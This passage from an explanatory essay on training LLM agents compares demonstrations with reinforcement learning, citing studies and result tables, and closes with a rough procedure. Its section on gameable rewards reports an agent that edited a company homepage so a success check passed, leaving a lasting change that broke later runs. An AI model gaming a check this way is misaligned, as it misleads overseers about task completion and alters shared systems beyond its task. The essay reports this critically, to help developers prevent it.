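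*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. As the lock got longer, a method with one-step links got worse faster than one with 64-step links. The one-step method's value estimates were also much less accurate, especially far from the end. Larger networks and slower learning hardly helped.

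They then trained four methods on four simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. All the methods failed completely at the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. One of the methods was plain behavior cloning, so RL wasn't the only method that struggled with long tasks.

Shortening the horizon helped both kinds of training. RL improved on many tasks when each value estimate covered several steps. Cloning improved when one network set intermediate goals and another chose actions to reach them. Only the researchers' own method, which combined both changes, made real progress on all four tasks, but it didn't master them.

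GRPO doesn't have this problem because it uses the final score directly. PPO can have it, particularly when $\lambda$ is close to zero, because its critic also learns by predicting later values.

### When to switch from demonstrations to rewards

If the agent rarely succeeds and an expert is available, it makes sense to start with demonstrations. The developer then has to decide how long to train on them. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. They trained the student on the teacher's successful runs, saved it at regular intervals, and started GRPO from several of the saved versions. Their compute estimate included the teacher's failed runs.

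The best settings for RL depend on one another and on the amount of SFT, so the researchers sampled 1,370 configurations and used statistical resampling to estimate which choices worked best. The table shows success rates on web tasks, both for new examples of tasks used in training ("new versions") and for kinds of task that weren't in training ("new tasks").

| Model | MiniWoB++, new versions | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new versions | WorkArena, new tasks |
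|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| RL only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| SFT only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

SFT followed by RL did better than either method alone, although its lead over SFT on WorkArena's new tasks was within the margin of error. On MiniWoB++, it matched the best SFT result with about 55 percent of the compute. Switching to RL early, but not at the start, worked best.

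RL can make little progress when successes are rare, as results on WorkArena show. RL alone brought no improvement on new versions of the training tasks. Even after SFT and RL, the student never solved 14 of the 33 tasks.

The tasks in this study take only 2 to 10 steps, so the best time to switch from SFT to RL may be different for long tasks. Some of the settings may not carry over either. For example, a discount factor of about 0.5 worked best after a lot of SFT, but it gives the first of 10 steps only 0.2 percent of the final reward, and the first of 64 steps practically none.

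### What RL adds after demonstrations

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, used very small networks, with about 10,000 parameters, as experts. The networks learned six kinds of game by trial and error on ordinary processors. The researchers converted recordings of the networks' play into text, fine-tuned language models on it and then trained the models further with PPO. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 models solved a four-by-four Sudoku.

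| Parameters | Before training | PPO only | SFT only | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 18% | 45% | 90% |
| 3 billion | 0% | 6% | 29% | 97% |
| 7 billion | 8% | 74% | 41% | 98% |

The largest model occasionally solved a puzzle before training, and PPO alone raised its success rate to 74 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model solved none before training and reached only 6 percent with PPO alone. SFT raised its success rate to 29 percent, which gave PPO enough successes to raise the rate to 97 percent. A modest result after SFT can therefore be a good starting point for RL.

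In other games, RL added very little. On a two-by-two puzzle cube scrambled with three turns, the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 89 percent of the time after SFT and 90 percent after PPO. In 2048, a number puzzle in which reaching the 2,048 tile takes more than 800 turns, the model's highest tile was 1,024 both before and after PPO. With PPO alone, it reached only 256. Copying therefore accounted for most of the model's performance, even in a game with hundreds of decisions. A small Llama model, however, improved from 128 after SFT to 1,024 after PPO.

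For Sudoku, the demonstrations didn't have to come from a strong player. Wang and colleagues also used a network that had completed only a tenth of its training and solved 55 percent of the puzzles. The 3-billion-parameter model that learned from it reached 98 percent after PPO. On the puzzle cube, however, the model that learned from a weak expert with a 34 percent success rate reached only 60 percent, compared with 90 percent when the expert was good.

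### When demonstrations make RL harder

More SFT can raise a model's score before RL but lower its score afterwards. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics demonstrations for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then used the same RL on both versions. The 32-pass version had a higher average on eight tests before RL (10.0 versus 9.1) but a lower one after RL (14.9 versus 17.0).

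The extra SFT had made the model overconfident. Its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 0.024 instead of 0.184. Its answers to the same problem were probably more alike, so RL had fewer differences to learn from. Training for 32 passes is extreme, though, and results for agents were mixed. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a Qwen3 model with excessive SFT did worse after RL on retail tasks (70.3 compared with 78.3) but better on airline tasks (19.9 compared with 16.1).

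Liu and colleagues also repaired the overtrained mathematics model by averaging its weights with those of the original model and resetting the neurons that contributed most to its overconfidence. The repaired model scored only 5.4 before RL but 17.5 afterwards. The score after SFT is therefore a poor guide to which version will do best after RL. Short RL trials from several saved versions would be more informative, although they can take a lot of compute.

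Demonstrations that are too difficult can also do harm. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions to up to 1,000 hard mathematics problems. Its average score fell from 24.6 to 16.3, and RL then raised it only to 17.4. RL without demonstrations did better, at 24.5.

Stopping SFT too soon can cause a similar problem. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, trained another 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, whose style was very different from the model's own. The model's accuracy dropped, rose above its starting level as the model adapted, then slipped again. On AIME 2024, the model scored 13.2 percent with RL alone, 11.9 percent with RL after a single pass of SFT, and 17.1 percent with RL after the amount of SFT that had scored best. For simple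 tool use with a small Llama model, the single pass led to slightly better results than the longer SFT.

### Using both at once

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a moment to switch by combining the two losses:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

SFT followed by RL corresponds to setting $\mu$, the weight on the SFT loss, to 1 and then to 0. In one version of CHORD, $\mu$ falls gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps. In another, $\mu$ stays at 0.1, but each token in the demonstrations gets a weight of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. A token with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, while tokens with $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$ have weights of about 0.01. The model therefore learns little from tokens it already expects, and tokens it finds very unlikely disrupt it less.

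| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 77.1 |
| Best-scoring SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD with falling $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 77.6 |
| CHORD with weighted tokens | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 78.5 |

AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, and the tool-use tasks involve only one turn, so the results don't show whether CHORD helps on long tasks. Its lead over SFT followed by RL is also small on most of the tests. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Limozin and colleagues found that such comparisons depended on details of the SFT, and that SFT followed by RL remained hard to beat when done carefully.

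Deng and colleagues combine the methods differently, by rewarding each step according to how closely it matches the expert's. The model is given the expert's previous steps, writes its own reasoning, and then produces the next step. The reward is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the length of the matching text and $T$ is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's. The model can get this reward even on problems it could never solve by itself.

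On the hard mathematics problems, this method raised the average score to 27.6, and ordinary RL afterwards raised it to 28.3. For software repair, the method used 5,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, split into 134,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model trained on these examples solved 8.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 4.2 percent for an earlier model trained by SFT from the same starting point. The earlier model came from another project, so differences in the data may explain part of the gap.

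Resemblance to the expert's step is a crude measure of whether a step is right. If the expert opens a file with `cat setup.py` and the comparison is character by character, `cat setup.cfg` scores 0.80 even though it opens the wrong file, while `less setup.py` opens the right one and scores 0.72. The model also practices each step only after the expert's earlier steps rather than its own, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

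### RL at selected turns

*PivotRL* (2026) describes a method that accepts any suitable action at a given turn, even if it looks nothing like the expert's. It starts with the same recordings used for SFT. At each recorded turn, the current model tries several actions, and a simple rule or another language model checks which are acceptable. The method keeps difficult turns where some actions pass and others fail, and uses GRPO to train on short attempts from those turns.

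Choosing the turns avoids a lot of wasted effort, because on randomly chosen turns from two benchmarks, 71 percent of the groups had only successes or only failures. The flexible checker matters as well. When the researchers used random turns and rewarded only exact matches with the expert, the model scored 57.3 on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use in conversation, slightly below its 58.4 with SFT.

The table compares the full method with SFT on the same data. All versions started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

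| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

PivotRL scored higher than SFT on every benchmark of the four except software repair. On tests outside these areas, such as mathematics and science questions, SFT lowered the average score by 9.5 points, while PivotRL left it almost unchanged. The paper reports that PivotRL came close to RL on complete software-repair runs with a quarter as many turns.

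The savings come from judging an action right away instead of waiting for the end of the run. The checker must therefore be able to identify acceptable actions, and it may miss harm that appears much later. In the shop, for example, a check of one morning's order might not reveal that a customer will leave three weeks later. PivotRL also doesn't train the agent in situations caused by the agent's own mistakes, because the turns come from the expert's runs.

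### Runs that don't fit in the prompt

Some runs are too long for the model to read at once. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce the results of research papers, a task that can take about 12 hours. They collected thousands of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split them into overlapping pieces. Each piece begins with the task and the part of the run where Claude reads the paper, then continues with a stretch of later turns. This lets the agent learn from late decisions with the task still in its context.

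With this training, the average run grew from 115 to 733 turns, and the agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such tasks, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. The starting model had received general SFT but no training on these long runs, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the new data and the splitting.

They then used RL with a time limit that increased in stages. A judge model graded the code the agent had written when time ran out, so an unfinished run could still earn partial credit. RL added 6.7 points and brought the score to 62.6, but 72 percent of the total gain came from SFT on the long runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 69.8.

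Model reports from 2026 describe a similar order. Reflection AI and the developers of ZGCM-1 put SFT first. According to *PivotRL*, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-3-Super with SFT, RL at selected turns and RL on complete runs. These reports don't test whether another order would have worked better.

### Rewards that can be gamed

RL reinforces any behavior that raises the score, even if it defeats the purpose of the task. In one WorkArena task, Vattikonda and colleagues wanted an agent to order hardware through a company's online catalogue. During long training, the agent instead edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form, which satisfied the program that checked for success. The change remained after the run and caused later agents to fail. The researchers recommend giving agents fewer permissions so they can't make lasting changes to the environment. SFT doesn't search for such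 shortcuts, but it copies the demonstrators' faults, such as the shopkeeper's failure to order ice cream. It can also copy shortcuts if a developer uses a faulty check to select the demonstrations.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps are a rough guide based on these results. No study has tested them as a whole.

1. **Check the reward.** Read some of the highest-scoring runs to see whether the agent did what the developer wanted. If it didn't, fix the check before using RL. If there is no reliable way to score the task, use demonstrations and, where possible, the expert's corrections.

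2. **Find out which mistakes can't be undone.** Let the agent practice in a simulator or on a copy that the developer can reset. In real use, require approval for actions such as deleting a database, however well the agent does in tests.

3. **Measure the success rate on each task.** Run the agent eight times on each of a sample of tasks. RL is worth trying if many tasks have both successes and failures. If the true success rate on a task is between 10 and 90 percent, at least 57 percent of groups of eight will have both. An average across tasks can mislead, because 50 percent may mean that the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

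4. **If the agent almost always fails and an expert is available, start with demonstrations.** Include complete runs, the expert's reasoning and some recoveries from mistakes. Save the model regularly, repeat the eight attempts with each version, and try RL once enough tasks have mixed results. If tests show that the agent fails mainly in situations it created itself, ask the expert for corrections there first.

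5. **If there is no expert, make the task easier.** Begin with short versions and increase the length gradually, or give partial credit for unfinished work. If the agent has succeeded even once, the developer can also work backward from the end of that run, as Du and colleagues did.
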